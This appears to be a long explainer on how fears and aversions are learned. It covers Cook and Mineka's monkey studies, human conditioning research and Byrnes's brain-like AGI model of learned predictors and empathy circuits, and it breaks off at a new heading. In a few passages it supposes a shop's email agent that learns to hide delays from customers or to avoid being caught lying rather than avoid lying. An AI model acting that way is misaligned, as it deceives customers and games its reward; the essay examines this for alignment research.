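The rats' readiness distinguishes one sense from another, but a readiness to fear snakes would have to be more selective and distinguish some visible objects from others. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka tested whether monkeys have one. They filmed monkeys that were frightened of a real snake and calm near wooden blocks, then edited the tapes to replace the snake and blocks with other objects. One group of laboratory-raised monkeys saw a monkey that appeared terrified of a toy snake and calm near artificial flowers. Another group saw the same reactions with the toy snake and flowers swapped.

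In this experiment, published by Cook and Mineka in 1990, the monkeys that had seen fear of the toy snake were afraid of toy snakes after twelve sessions, while those that had seen fear of the flowers were afraid of neither object. In a simpler experiment from 1989, each group saw fear of only one of the two objects, and again the monkeys learned to fear only the toy snake. In another experiment in the 1989 paper, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. None of the observers had left the laboratory or seen any of these things before, real or artificial, so earlier experience cannot explain the difference.

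When Cook and Mineka used the same flowers and toy snakes to signal food, monkeys learned about the flowers as readily as about the snakes. This suggests that flowers are not simply hard for monkeys to learn about.

The psychologist Graham Davey raised a different objection in 1995. The monkeys on the tapes had all originally been reacting to a snake. If monkeys react differently to different threats, the observer monkeys may have recognised fear of a snake and found it irrelevant to a flower. Davey suggested that they could have learned such signals from adults in the laboratory. Öhman and Mineka reply that vervet monkeys have distinct signals for different predators but that nobody has found them in rhesus monkeys. They add that such signals, if they existed, would strengthen the evolutionary argument.

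That reply is reasonable, but it leaves open what the monkeys are prepared for. The innate part might concern the sight of a snake or the way another monkey behaves near one. In either case, something in an inexperienced monkey's brain has to tell a toy snake from a flower. The snake-responsive neurons that Van Le and colleagues recorded are one candidate.

### Snakes, guns and sockets

Experiments with people have produced much less consistent results. Arne Öhman's group in Sweden began them in the 1970s, pairing pictures with electric shocks and measuring skin conductance, which rises as a person sweats. In a 1975 experiment with 120 people, each picture lasted eight seconds and ended with a shock that participants had chosen as uncomfortable but not painful. Control groups instead saw the pictures with shocks that were not timed to them, or with no shocks. After the shocks stopped, people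 who had received one shock after a picture such as a snake still responded more strongly than the controls. Even five shocks did not produce a lasting response to neutral pictures.

In 1976 Öhman's group showed each person two pictures of the same kind, such as a snake and a spider or a flower and a mushroom, and gave a shock after only one of them. Sixty people took part in one of these experiments and forty in another. During extinction, when the shocks had stopped, people who had seen snakes and spiders continued to distinguish the picture that had been paired with a shock from the safe one for longer than the others did. But they had not learned the difference any faster. Öhman and Mineka suggest that everyone learned too quickly for a difference in speed to show up.

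Other laboratories often failed to find slower extinction. Stussi, in *Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases*, cites a 1987 review by the clinical psychologist Richard McNally as evidence that preparedness effects don't always replicate. Öhman and Mineka attribute these failures to flawed replications, including one in which people barely learned to expect the shock. But Åhs and colleagues systematically reviewed 23 studies in 2018 and found a statistically significant effect in only 10 of 27 tests.

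In *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice objects that counting significant results ignores statistical power, a study's chance of detecting a real effect. He estimates that preparedness accounts for about 3.5 per cent of the relevant variation in responses, or 1.2 per cent without the studies from Öhman's group. If the lower figure is right, a typical study of 54 people had a 27 to 54 per cent chance of finding the effect, and a reliable test would need 100 to 230 people. He also found more very small p-values among the significant results than selective reporting alone would produce. He concludes that the evidence tentatively supports slower extinction, but that the effect may be too weak to explain phobias.

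The dates of the studies give another reason for caution. Del Giudice corrected a few errors in the review and ended up with 26 usable tests. All eight tests published between 1975 and 1981 were significant, but only three of the eighteen published later were. Among those eighteen, chance alone would produce about one significant result, and a small effect that each test had a 36 per cent chance of detecting would produce six or seven. Three significant results are compatible with a weak effect but are not strong evidence of one.

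Even a reliable difference between snakes and flowers could come from culture, since people hear many frightening things about snakes. Modern threats help separate the effects of culture from those of evolution, because guns also have a bad reputation but are too recent to have shaped human evolution. Öhman and Mineka discuss three such comparisons. In 1981, Hugdahl and Kärker found that extinction was slower for snakes and spiders than for electric sockets. In 1986, Edwin Cook and colleagues used a loud noise instead of a shock and found that extinction was slower for snakes than for guns, but not slower than for household objects.

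The third comparison, by Hugdahl and Johnsen in 1989, supports a cultural explanation. They found that pictures of a gun pointed at the viewer, followed by a loud noise, conditioned people as effectively as pictures of a snake followed by a shock. Öhman and Mineka argue that the noise only increased an existing fear of guns pointed at the viewer. People responded strongly to those pictures before any noise, and continued to do so even when the noise followed only guns that pointed sideways. This reading is plausible, but the other two comparisons are hardly decisive either.

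Davey explained the human results by arguing that people come to the laboratory already believing that snakes are more likely than flowers to have unpleasant consequences, so they take longer to believe that the shocks have stopped. Tomarken, Mineka and Cook found a bias of this kind in 1989. They showed people 72 pictures, each followed at random by a shock, a tone or nothing. A shock followed the snake or spider pictures a third of the time, but people who were afraid of these animals greatly overestimated how often it did. They judged the other combinations of picture and outcome fairly accurately. Öhman and Mineka treat this bias as a sign of preparedness, but it fits Davey's explanation just as well.

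Seligman's prediction about reasoning has fared worst, at least in the laboratory. In *“Prepared” fear or socio-cultural learning?*, Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020) told people after conditioning that no more shocks would come. This eliminated the learned fear of snakes and spiders as well as the fear of guns. But a mild fear acquired an hour ago may yield to reasoning more easily than a phobia.

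Newer work has revised the account of how preparedness affects learning. In 2025 Stussi pooled four earlier experiments from Geneva, with 247 people in total. Each person saw two threatening pictures (angry faces or snakes), two pleasant ones (babies, happy faces or erotic scenes) and two neutral ones. One picture of each pair came with a shock on five of its seven appearances. Later, each of the six pictures appeared six times without shocks. The model that best fitted the responses had separate learning rates for trials with and without a shock.

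Stussi found no evidence that the learning rate for trials with a shock depended on the kind of picture. The learning rate for trials without a shock was lower for threatening pictures than for neutral ones, so the learned fear lasted longer. In the rule above, λ is 0 when no shock comes, so if V starts at 0.875, three such trials reduce it to 0.109 at α = 0.5, but only to 0.638 at α = 0.1. (These rates are illustrative, not Stussi's estimates.) On this evidence, preparedness in people makes fears last longer rather than making them faster to learn.

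Surprisingly, pleasant pictures had the same effect as threatening ones. Stussi concludes that the effect depends on how relevant a picture is to a person's concerns, whether it is pleasant or threatening. This was a reanalysis of the experiments that first suggested the pattern, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

A comparison of old and modern dangers also gave ambiguous results. Neuroscience News' *Evolution of Fear* (2026) describes how Iveta Štolhoferová, Eva Landová and colleagues showed 119 people photographs of venomous snakes, heights, firearms or airborne disease. Snakes and heights produced the most intense sweating, but snakes, firearms and disease produced reactions about equally often. The experiment measured adults' existing reactions, not how they acquired them, so it provides little evidence about preparedness.

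### Applying preparedness to lies

The programmers of the shop's email agent could try to prepare it to learn an aversion to deception by setting α at 0.5 when a penalty follows a deceptive reply and at 0.1 when it follows any other reply. But the program would have to identify deceptive replies before it could choose α. A bias towards particular cues needs something that recognises those cues, and no fixed circuit seems able to recognise deception.

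Because the recogniser would only adjust a learning rate, it could at least be cruder than one that triggered an aversion directly, and might be good enough even with far too many false alarms for that purpose. If it misclassified an honest apology as a lie, the error would have no effect unless a penalty followed, and then the agent would learn too much from that penalty.

Even a perfect recogniser would not help with lies that nobody discovers. Preparedness changes how much an agent learns from a bad outcome, and an undiscovered lie brings no penalty. λ is therefore 0, and V also starts at 0, so ΔV is 0 whatever the value of α.

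A high learning rate also does not determine what the agent learns. Suppose the programmers gave up on recognising lies and instead raised α for every message about a parcel's location. If customers sometimes cancelled when they heard of a delay, the agent would quickly learn an aversion to telling them the truth about delays.

A bias toward linking particular sensory channels can work without a recogniser of this kind. A rat can connect taste with illness without identifying poison. Garcia and colleagues thought such learning depended on the two signals converging in the brain. Genes could plausibly wire that convergence, because signals from the tongue and the gut arrive at what Turner calls predictable neural addresses. People's fear of snakes may also depend partly on a sensory channel. Edwin Cook and colleagues found slower extinction when the unpleasant event was felt on the skin, such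 as a shock or a vibration, but not reliably when it was only a noise. They suggested that people are prepared to connect small animals with injuries to the skin.

People lie in speech, in writing, with gestures and by keeping quiet, so no single channel is specific to lying. Genes might instead raise the learning rate whenever the brain region for thinking about others' beliefs is active. But honest conversation engages that region too, so the higher rate would be just as likely to teach someone to avoid confessing, after a confession angered a friend, as to avoid lying.

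Delay makes the problem harder. Rats can connect a taste with an illness that begins four to six hours later, but Domjan notes that nobody has found learning over such delays in other situations. A customer might discover the agent's lie after three weeks, when the agent has sent thousands of other messages. The agent could still connect her complaint with the right email by remembering what it had told her and working out why she was angry. But it would be using its world-model to identify the lie rather than a prepared association.

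Stussi's results suggest a bias that would not need an innate picture of its object. If a learned reaction lasts longer when its cue matters to the person, the brain could work out what matters from everything the person has learned to value, including things as abstract as a reputation. Such a bias would apply to lies only after lying had already come to matter to the person. It could help to preserve an aversion to deception but wouldn't create one. (Models of persistent avoidance, which concern how such an aversion might last, raise separate questions.)

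### Are people prepared to learn moral norms?

People nevertheless learn to disapprove of lying, mostly as children. Perhaps evolution prepared them to learn moral norms in general, which would not require a circuit that recognises lies. Carruthers defends a view of this kind, proposing that people have innate adaptations for culture, including biases in what they learn and emotional learning mechanisms that let them acquire their society's values quickly. In 2006, Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich similarly suggested that innate mechanisms identify the norms of a child's community and motivate the child to follow and enforce those norms for their own sake.

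Young children do pick up rules quickly. In an experiment published in 2008 by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, an adult showed two- and three-year-olds how to play a new game with a made-up name. A puppet then said it would play the game but did something different. The three-year-olds in particular protested and told the puppet it was doing it wrong.

This result supports the idea that children are ready to learn norms, but the rule was arbitrary. The children could not have had an innate concept of that game, so they must have worked out from the adult's behaviour what counted as a mistake. The same ability would let them learn a rule against lying or a rule about which hand to eat with. It would also let them learn to admire the successful cheating of strangers if their community admired it.

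Monkeys are prepared to learn some fears more readily than others. In Cook and Mineka's experiment, two groups of monkeys watched other monkeys show the same terror, but only the group that saw it paired with a toy snake learned the fear. An equivalent finding for norms would be that children learn a rule against deceiving faster than an arbitrary rule when adults disapprove equally of breaking either. The children would also have to be as inexperienced as the monkeys, which had never seen a snake before the experiment. That isn't possible, because any child who can talk has already heard someone object to a lie.

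The case for an innate category therefore has to rest on indirect evidence. Carruthers looks for three signs that knowledge is innate: it would have been useful to our ancestors, people everywhere have it, and it appears early in infancy with little opportunity for learning. An aversion to being deceived would surely have been useful. But if every society condemns some lies, people everywhere could have learned from experience that lies do harm. A child who can say that a lie was wrong has already spent years listening to adults, and may have learned the judgment from them. Communities also differ over which deceptions are wrong, and many people accept a bluff at cards or polite praise for a bad meal. These differences are easier to explain if people learn from one another which deceptions are acceptable.

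The evidence that people are prepared to learn about others' reactions is somewhat better. In 1978 Öhman and Ulf Dimberg paired pictures of faces with shocks. People learned to expect a shock after angry, happy and neutral faces alike, but only the response to angry faces resisted extinction. Stussi's experiments, in which happy faces also had a lasting effect, suggest that anger may not be special. Either way, a fairly simple visual detector might recognise an expression, which makes expressions a more plausible starting point for innate learning than lies.

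A child could also learn an aversion to lying from other people's anger at lies, which would supply the bad outcome that an undiscovered lie lacks. She doesn't have to be caught lying herself, because she can watch her brother get into trouble for a lie or hear her parents condemn a politician for one. If her aversion then attaches to the idea of lying, she may feel uneasy about telling a lie that nobody will ever discover.

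But people get angry only about lies they have discovered or suspect. Every angry reaction to a real lie that a child sees would therefore fit the idea of "a lie that somebody notices" as well as it fits the idea of "a lie". A child who learned to fear lying would avoid it, while a child who learned to fear being noticed would take care not to get caught. Preparedness theory does not predict which fear she will learn. That depends on how the brain generalises from its examples.

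## How a crude alarm can train a detector for a concept

People who are nervous around spiders also become nervous when a friend says there is a big one on the wall behind them. In Byrnes's account, the friend's words activate the listener's learned concept "spider", and a circuit that has learned to connect this concept with alarm makes the listener nervous. A hardwired spider detector can't cause this reaction, since no spider is in view and the words don't look or sound like one, but its earlier alarms trained the circuit.

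### Context, output and supervisor

Byrnes describes such learned predictors most fully in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*. A predictor has three connections to the rest of the brain: the context, which is the set of signals it can base a prediction on; the output, which is the prediction; and the supervisor, which is the ground-truth signal that arrives moments later. In his example, someone on a golf course shouts "Fore!", and half a second later a ball hits a player in the face. After this happens enough times, the player flinches at the shout alone. The context can include any number of irrelevant signals, because the learning algorithm searches for the useful ones and ignores the rest.

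For spiders, the supervisor is a brainstem detector for skittering shapes, and the context is whatever is active in the world-model. Suppose a girl knows what spiders are but has no feelings about them until one runs across the floor. The detector sets off an innate alarm while her concept "spider" is active. The predictor's output was zero, which was wrong, so the learning algorithm strengthens the connection from "spider" to the output.

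A simple rule for this, standard in machine learning, is:

Δw = η(s − ŝ)x

Here x is 1 when a given feature of the context, such as the concept "spider", is active and 0 when it isn't. The weight w is the strength of the connection from that feature to the output, and Δw is the change in that weight. The supervisor's signal s is 1 if the alarm goes off and 0 if it doesn't. The prediction ŝ is the sum of the weights of all the active features, so s − ŝ is the error. The learning rate is η.

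With only one active feature, this rule matches the one for prepared associations, so at η = 0.5 the girl's first three spiders raise the weight of "spider" to 0.875. The two rules differ when several features are active, because all of the active features share one error.

Byrnes sketches how neurons might do something similar. A circuit would track which context signals were unusually likely to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor did, and connect those signals to its output. He calls this a grossly oversimplified toy model. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he places the predictors for innate reactions mostly in small clusters of neurons in the amygdala, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens.

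The brain would need many supervisors, because alarm, goosebumps and crying each require a separate one. Asterisk cites some evidence from fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each sending signals to its own compartments of the fly's main learning centre. Evolution can evidently build many separate teaching signals into one small brain, but this is little evidence that a human predictor could learn from something as abstract as a concept.

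A hardwired flinch works the first time, whereas the golfer has to be hit before his predictor learns anything. But the predictor can learn dangers his ancestors never met, such as the low ceiling of a particular cave. It can also use learned concepts as cues, including the knowledge that he is playing golf. And it learns faster than it would by trial and error, because the supervisor supplies the correct answer, while a penalty gives only a bad score and the learner must still find a better response.

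### Redirecting attention

The rule strengthens every feature that is active when the alarm goes off, even those unrelated to spiders. Byrnes's example of an unrelated feature is a daydream about Taylor Swift. If the girl is daydreaming when her first spider appears, "spider" and the daydream both have x = 1. The prediction is 0 and the alarm is 1, so at η = 0.5 each feature gains a weight of 0.5. The next time she has the daydream, with no spider present, the prediction is 0.5 and she feels half the alarm.

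The error also leaves her fear of spiders too weak. "Spider" and the daydream now add up to a prediction of 1, so another spider during another daydream would change nothing. A spider on its own would produce a prediction of only 0.5.

Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this by controlling attention. When the skittering detector fires, it also triggers an orienting reflex, which turns the eyes and head towards the spider. In his account, part of the reflex acts on the cortex. A person can picture a singer's new dress while looking at a swamp because the visual areas that support imagination can disconnect from what the eyes see. Involuntary attention reconnects them, so the girl's next thought has to be about what is in front of her. By the time the weights change, the daydream has stopped and its x is 0, so its Δw is 0.5 × 1 × 0 = 0, while "spider" still gains 0.5.

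The brainstem may also control the predictor's learning rate, η. Byrnes proposes that η drops to zero unless the girl is paying attention to what she sees. This would let her imagine a spider, and feel uneasy about it, without the predictor learning from the absence of a real one.

This second mechanism makes the first more important, because a mistaken link to the daydream no longer corrects itself. If η were always 0.5, each peaceful daydream would halve the link's weight, from 0.5 to 0.25 and then 0.125. But η is zero during daydreams, so the weight stays at 0.5. The girl's attention therefore has to shift before the predictor learns, or she could be left with a lasting unease about Taylor Swift.

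In a discussion that Byrnes copied into the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a critic argued that attention doesn't isolate the spider well enough. If a spider landed on an old exercise bike in a dark basement, the critic said, they would pay attention to the bike too, but they didn't expect to become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes had first said that attention moves about ten times a second and would mostly be on the spider. After this example, he conceded that the predictor does learn something about the bike, but argued that the effect is usually too weak to notice.

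Suppose η is 0.1 and an update gives the bike, the basement and the dim light a weight of 0.1 each. An exercise bike in a bright gym then produces a prediction of 0.1, which may well go unnoticed, but the original bike in the same dim basement produces 0.3. Byrnes expects that a noticeable fear of exercise bikes would take several spiders on several bikes in different places. Meanwhile, encounters with harmless bikes would reduce the bike's weight again. For someone who already fears spiders, the bike would gain even less weight, because "spider" would already predict most of the alarm and leave little error to update the other weights.

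That answer is reasonable, but it relies partly on repetition rather than on attention alone. A concept becomes strongly linked to the alarm when it is present at many alarms whose other circumstances differ. Byrnes describes the predictors as rock-solid in his mind, but the attention mechanism as a newer idea he feels pretty good about. He doesn't know how the brainstem would carry it out, though one of his candidates is acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that influences attention.

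### Alarm at a spider out of sight

After the girl has encountered three spiders, her brother tells her that one is behind her. His words activate her concept "spider", and the predictor's output rises to 0.875. The Steering Subsystem can use this output in place of a signal from the skittering detector and start the innate reaction, so her heart races even though she has seen nothing. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode" and compares it to a self-fulfilling prophecy, because predicting the reaction causes it.

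While the Steering Subsystem defers, the circuit's output is also its training target, so s equals ŝ, the error is zero, and the weights don't change. According to *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, a closed loop of this kind lets the circuit predict events much more than a fraction of a second ahead, such as a meal in the next ten minutes. Byrnes thinks some of these longer-range predictors make up the critic that rates plans.

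The loop matters for motivation because the accepted alarm can carry a real penalty. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes distinguishes generalisation upstream of the reward signal from generalisation downstream of it. Downstream, the value function may rate a new situation as bad because it resembles an old one. Upstream, a predictor that feeds into the reward function generalises, so the new situation brings a penalty of its own.

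Suppose the sight of a spider brings the girl a reward of −4, and her value function has learned to rate it at −4. She then shuts her eyes while the spider is still there. At first the rating stays at −4, because the new situation resembles the old one. But if only the skittering detector can trigger the penalty, the reward is now 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, and ignoring later rewards, the rating moves to −2, then −1, then −0.5 as she repeats the experience, so she learns that shutting her eyes stops the penalty.

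With upstream generalisation, she still believes that a spider is nearby, so the predictor keeps sending an alarm. If the alarm is three-quarters of full strength and the penalty is in proportion, she receives a reward of −3 each time, and the rating settles at −3. She now has a reason to leave the room or find a jar. (The predictor's own link has to survive these episodes too, which depends on when it learns.)

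Byrnes first set out the distinction in *Social drives 1*, with the example of someone who is puzzled by an important person's remark and realises an hour later that it was a compliment. The listener feels pleasure upon realising this, even though nothing they see or hear has changed.

An undiscovered lie, like a spider when one's eyes are closed, doesn't set off the crude alarm. If the shop's email agent were penalised only for complaints, any aversion to lying that extended to undiscoverable lies would wear off as those lies went unpunished. A predictor upstream of the reward could keep penalising them, but only if it had learned to respond to the lie rather than the complaint.

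### Fears of whole categories

Experiments can test part of this account by checking whether people's learned fear attaches to a concept or only to the particular things they saw. In *Role of conceptual knowledge in learning and retention of conditioned fear*, Dunsmoor, Martin and LaBar (2011) showed people 80 pictures, half of animals and half of tools. Some were typical, such as a dog or a hammer, and others were unusual, such as a leaf insect. Each picture appeared once, for six seconds. For half of the participants, a shock to the wrist accompanied half of the animal pictures and none of the tool pictures. For the rest, the categories were reversed.

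Each picture appeared only once, so learning only that the dog was dangerous would not have helped anyone predict the next shock. The 24 people in the analysis still expected shocks more for the dangerous category, and this difference appeared within the first ten pictures of each kind. They also sweated more in response to that category. Both effects appeared whether the dangerous category was animals or tools. In a surprise test the next day, people remembered pictures from the dangerous category better, including those shown without a shock.

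Under the update rule, the overlap between the pictures would explain the result. The feature "animal" was active forty times, and each shock added to its weight, while the weight of "dog" could change only once because that feature was active only once.

However, animals also look alike in some ways. Dunsmoor and colleagues acknowledge that tools tend to have more straight lines than animals, so curves might have predicted the shocks. They used fish, birds, insects and mammals to reduce this possibility, but could not rule it out. Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues (2014), in *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction*, avoided the problem by inventing the categories. They trained people to treat eight abstract figures as two groups of four, then paired one figure with a shock. Both sweating and the expectation of a shock spread to the other three figures in its group. Shared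 appearance is a poor explanation for this spread because the groups were arbitrary.

Fear can also spread between connected ideas. In *Conceptual similarity promotes generalization of higher order fear learning*, Dunsmoor, White and LaBar (2011) first taught people to associate two cues, then paired one with a shock and measured sweating in response to the other. Fear spread more to the other cue when the two were conceptually similar.

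How far a fear spreads within a category is harder to predict, but it may depend on how typical the feared member is. People tend to think that what is true of sparrows is true of birds in general, but are more cautious about extending what is true of penguins. In *Stimulus Typicality Determines How Broadly Fear Is Generalized* (2014), Dunsmoor and Murphy reported that fear followed the same pattern, spreading more readily from typical to unusual members than in the opposite direction. This would be useful to know when training an aversion to deception, because a crude alarm might catch only flatly false statements, and the aversion should also cover misleading half-truths.

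However, their study had only 37 participants, and the effect appeared in sweating but not in what people said they expected. In 2021 Wong and Beckers found it only in expectations, and only among people with low anxiety. Zaman, Wester and colleagues (2026), in *Bitten by the Dog, Afraid of the Hedgehog*, then ran a larger test with birds and mammals, fixing their methods and analyses in advance. They analysed data from 74 people. Half learned to fear pictures of three typical members of one category, and half learned to fear pictures of three unusual ones. Each picture appeared three times, twice with a shock. Everyone then saw three new members of the same category, without shocks. The two groups did not differ reliably in expectations or in sweating. Typicality therefore doesn't seem to be a dependable way to extend fear to new members of a category.

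More important for Byrnes's account, Zaman and colleagues also found that people expected shocks more for new members of the dangerous category than for new members of the safe one, but did not sweat measurably more. One possible reason is that people may have learned about each picture separately, since only three pictures had come with shocks and each was repeated twice. Dunsmoor, Martin and LaBar had paired twenty different pictures with shocks and continued the shocks throughout. If the sweating response depends on a predictor like Byrnes's, more varied examples should give the shared concept a stronger weight.

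Varied training can also make fear spread too far, though. In *We have nothing to fear but everything*, one group of people received shocks paired with bananas, and another received shocks paired with various fruits. The second group's fear extended to vegetables, which had never been paired with a shock. An alarm that fires on a wide range of lies might similarly teach an aversion to some honest statements.

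### Fears learned from a sentence

A laboratory experiment tested a warning like the brother's. In *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001), Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told people that they might receive a shock when they saw one cue, and that another cue was safe. The participants had never received a shock with either cue. Brain scans still showed more activity in the left amygdala during the threatening cue, and a region called the insula responded too. People whose amygdala responded more also tended to sweat more.

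In Byrnes's terms, people already had a concept of an electric shock that was connected to alarm. The instruction changed their world-model so that the cue brought the idea of a shock to mind, and that idea triggered alarm through the existing connection. The instruction need not have changed any weight in the predictor. This would explain how people can come to fear something without being hurt by it. It also agrees with the experiment by Luck and colleagues, in which telling people that the shocks were over eliminated their learned fear.

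The review *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing* reports that the amygdala, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex respond when people learn about a threat by receiving shocks themselves, by watching someone else receive them, or by being told about it.

A scan can show that the amygdala is active when people are afraid, but not that this activity produces the fear. In March 2026, *The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction* still described its causal role in human threat learning as unconfirmed and debated. The instruction experiments are therefore good evidence that a sentence can trigger a bodily reaction, but much weaker evidence that the reaction depends on a learned predictor located where Byrnes places it.

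The participants could also put the rule into words. Someone who thinks "animals mean shocks" may sweat because of that thought, in which case reasoning did what Byrnes attributes to the predictor. His model allows for this, because a conscious thought is part of the context, but that makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

The experimenters had also solved the hardest part of the problem by sorting the pictures into animals and tools beforehand. A computer then delivered shocks with half of the animal pictures and never with a tool, so the participants' brains received a training signal with no false alarms about the category. The experiments make it plausible that people can learn a bodily reaction to a concept from a good signal, but they don't make it plausible that a fixed circuit could supply such a signal without someone to sort the examples.

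### From crude cues to learned concepts

Laughter may be a case in which a fixed circuit supplies a good enough training signal. Asterisk describes Byrnes's view that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects signs of mild danger, such as tickling, but is otherwise safe. Researchers have found circuits of this kind in rats. Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo. Over the years, a predictor trained on such moments could come to respond to confusion or social awkwardness, and so to jokes, which, like lies, have no characteristic look. However, nobody has traced the path from tickling to jokes in the brain, and children also learn what is funny by hearing others laugh.

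In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman took a similar approach in a computational model of how infants learn to recognise hands. They proposed that infants have an innate detector for events in which one object makes another move. As Asterisk explains, whatever causes the motion is usually a hand, so these events can teach a learning system to recognise hands. If the infant also has an innate face detector, which draws attention to the eyes, the system can then use the hands to learn where people are looking, on the assumption that eyes tend to point towards hands. A chain in which each detector trains the next could in principle reach concepts far removed from the original cue, although errors at one step would carry over to the next.

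Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, proposed a related idea in 2022, the same year as Byrnes's original series. He called it "proxy matching" and suggested that simple innate proxies could pick out the learned concepts that correlate with them. A proxy only has to be active at roughly the right times for the brain to find the matching concept, so it doesn't have to contain the concept itself.

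The main difference from Byrnes's predictor is in how the concept is found, and it shows up when the crude detector makes mistakes. Take the walker's snake detector, which fired at 90 of 100 snakes and at 495 of 9,900 other things. Suppose that the walker has a concept of a long thin thing as well as a concept of a snake, and that 1,000 of his 10,000 glimpses are of long thin things, including all the snakes. In a simple version of proxy matching, the brain would calculate how strongly the detector's firing correlated with each concept, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and choose the higher. The outcome depends on what sets off the false alarms:

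| | Correlation with "snake" | Correlation with "long thin thing" |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms scattered at random | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| False alarms only at sticks and ropes | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Both rows have the same number of false alarms. When the false alarms are random, "snake" is the better match, and the walker learns a concept that is more accurate than the detector that trained it. His concept can ignore a shadow that set off the detector and recognise a motionless snake that the detector missed. When every false alarm comes from a stick or a rope, the brain picks the wrong concept, and more glimpses would not correct it.

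Byrnes's predictor can give weight to both concepts. If the false alarms happen only at sticks and ropes, and the learning rate is low enough to average over many glimpses, the weights would settle at 0.55 for "long thin thing" and 0.35 for "snake". A snake activates both and gives a prediction of 0.9, while a stick gives 0.55. The walker would fear snakes more than sticks, but he would still feel more than half the alarm at a stick he had clearly recognised as one. The predictor learned to predict the alarm, and it does so accurately, because the alarm goes off at more than half of the sticks and ropes he sees.

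A low learning rate requires many examples. At η = 0.01, a new link takes 69 alarms to reach half of its final strength, which would take about 35 years for someone who meets two snakes a year. A higher rate needs fewer examples but gives each false alarm more influence. Attention and an evolved readiness to learn can reduce the number of examples needed by narrowing down the candidates.

Byrnes's predictor, the hand detector and proxy matching therefore all need a crude alarm that fires on enough true instances of the concept, and the concept must explain the firing better than other concepts do. Pain easily meets the first requirement, because an injury nearly always hurts the person who has it. But it doesn't meet the second for the concept "harm to someone", because "harm to me" explains the pain much better.

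## From one's own pain to harm done to others

A girl who sees her brother trap his fingers in a door may wince, although nothing has touched her hand. In Byrnes's account, her predictor for pain learned from her own injuries, and her brain uses the same predictor in a special way while she is thinking about him. The predictor can't have learned from his injuries, because they don't hurt her.

Byrnes gave a simple version of the idea in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. "My stomach is getting punched" and "his stomach is getting punched" are different patterns in the world-model, but they overlap, so a predictor that has learned to produce a cringe for the first will produce a weaker cringe for the second. He calls this weaker response a "transient empathetic simulation". It is as quick and involuntary as recognising a chair. Ordinary empathy lasts longer and can take effort, and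 he thinks that during it one's own feelings come to match the other person's. A transient simulation can also trigger the opposite feeling, such as pleasure at a rival's misery.

Overlap alone would not keep the girl wincing for long. Each time her brother got hurt and she didn't, the predictor would learn from the error, and the weaker cringe would fade. Byrnes makes a similar objection in *Against empathy-by-default*, a reply to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge had argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally from learned models of reward and did not have to evolve for its social benefits. Byrnes answers that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If he is right, something has to stop the predictor from learning the difference between the girl's pain and her brother's.

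### The compassion and spite circuit

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a circuit that would do this. While the girl pays attention to her own body, a predictor learns to match her Steering Subsystem's signal for pleasure or displeasure, using her learned concepts of bodily feelings as context. It learns that the conscious feeling of displeasure goes with actual displeasure. This turns an unlabelled pattern in the world-model into a signal on a fixed line that innate circuits can use.

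A separate signal indicates that she is thinking of another person. Hardwired detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch it on, and a learned predictor extends it to people who are absent. This signal briefly withdraws her attention from her own bodily state. Her concepts of feelings then settle on whatever best fits the rest of her thought about her brother. The predictor also stops learning, so the lack of pain in her own fingers doesn't count as an error.

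The Steering Subsystem now reads the predictor's output as her brother's feeling. A friend-or-enemy variable determines whether his displeasure is bad or good for her. Her arousal, a brief jump in alertness when she notices him, determines how strongly she reacts. Byrnes added arousal because some people's feelings matter more to us than others'. He feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but reacts more strongly to his boss. In pseudocode:

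```
if attending_to_own_body:
    train feeling_predictor(feeling_concepts) to match own_pleasure

if person_detectors or person_predictor(thought):
    attending_to_own_body = False      # for a fraction of a second
    feeling = feeling_predictor(feeling_concepts)
    reward  = friend_or_enemy * arousal * feeling
```

With invented numbers, the last line gives these results:

| Who is hurt | Friend or enemy | Arousal | Apparent feeling | Reward |
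|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend, in plain view | +1 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| An enemy, in plain view | −0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| A stranger in a news report | +0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.01 |

The girl finds her friend's injury unpleasant, so she has a reason to help. She finds her enemy's injury pleasant because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. She doesn't see or hear the stranger, so the circuit responds only if the words make her think of a person, and even then the penalty is one eightieth of the penalty for the friend's injury.

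In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses the name "Sympathy Reward" for the pleasure and displeasure a person gets from a friend's apparent feelings when the friend isn't thinking about the person. The same circuit produces other rewards when the friend is thinking about that person.

Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of the circuit than the earlier ones. He is equally sure of the hardwired detectors for people and the predictors, and about equally confident in the reading of another person's feelings and the control of attention. The compassion and spite circuit built from these parts is newer and more speculative, and he calls it "oversimplified at best". The latest version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a May 2026 preprint, still presents the answer as a sketch.

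His evidence for transient empathetic simulations is partly introspective. He feels especially proud at the exact moment he imagines a friend being impressed. He also argues that his model of the brain would produce such signals automatically, and says he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. The last argument is weak, because it depends on both the model and his ability to imagine alternatives.

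Nobody has located the circuit either. Byrnes guesses that the signal for thinking of a person is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and suggests finding a hardwired face detector and tracing where its output goes. When a commenter proposed testing his ideas with facial muscle recordings, he replied that he could easily explain either result. So the psychological experiments on harm aversion can't confirm his circuit, though they can show whether people and animals need one like it.

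### Rats that avoid hurting other rats

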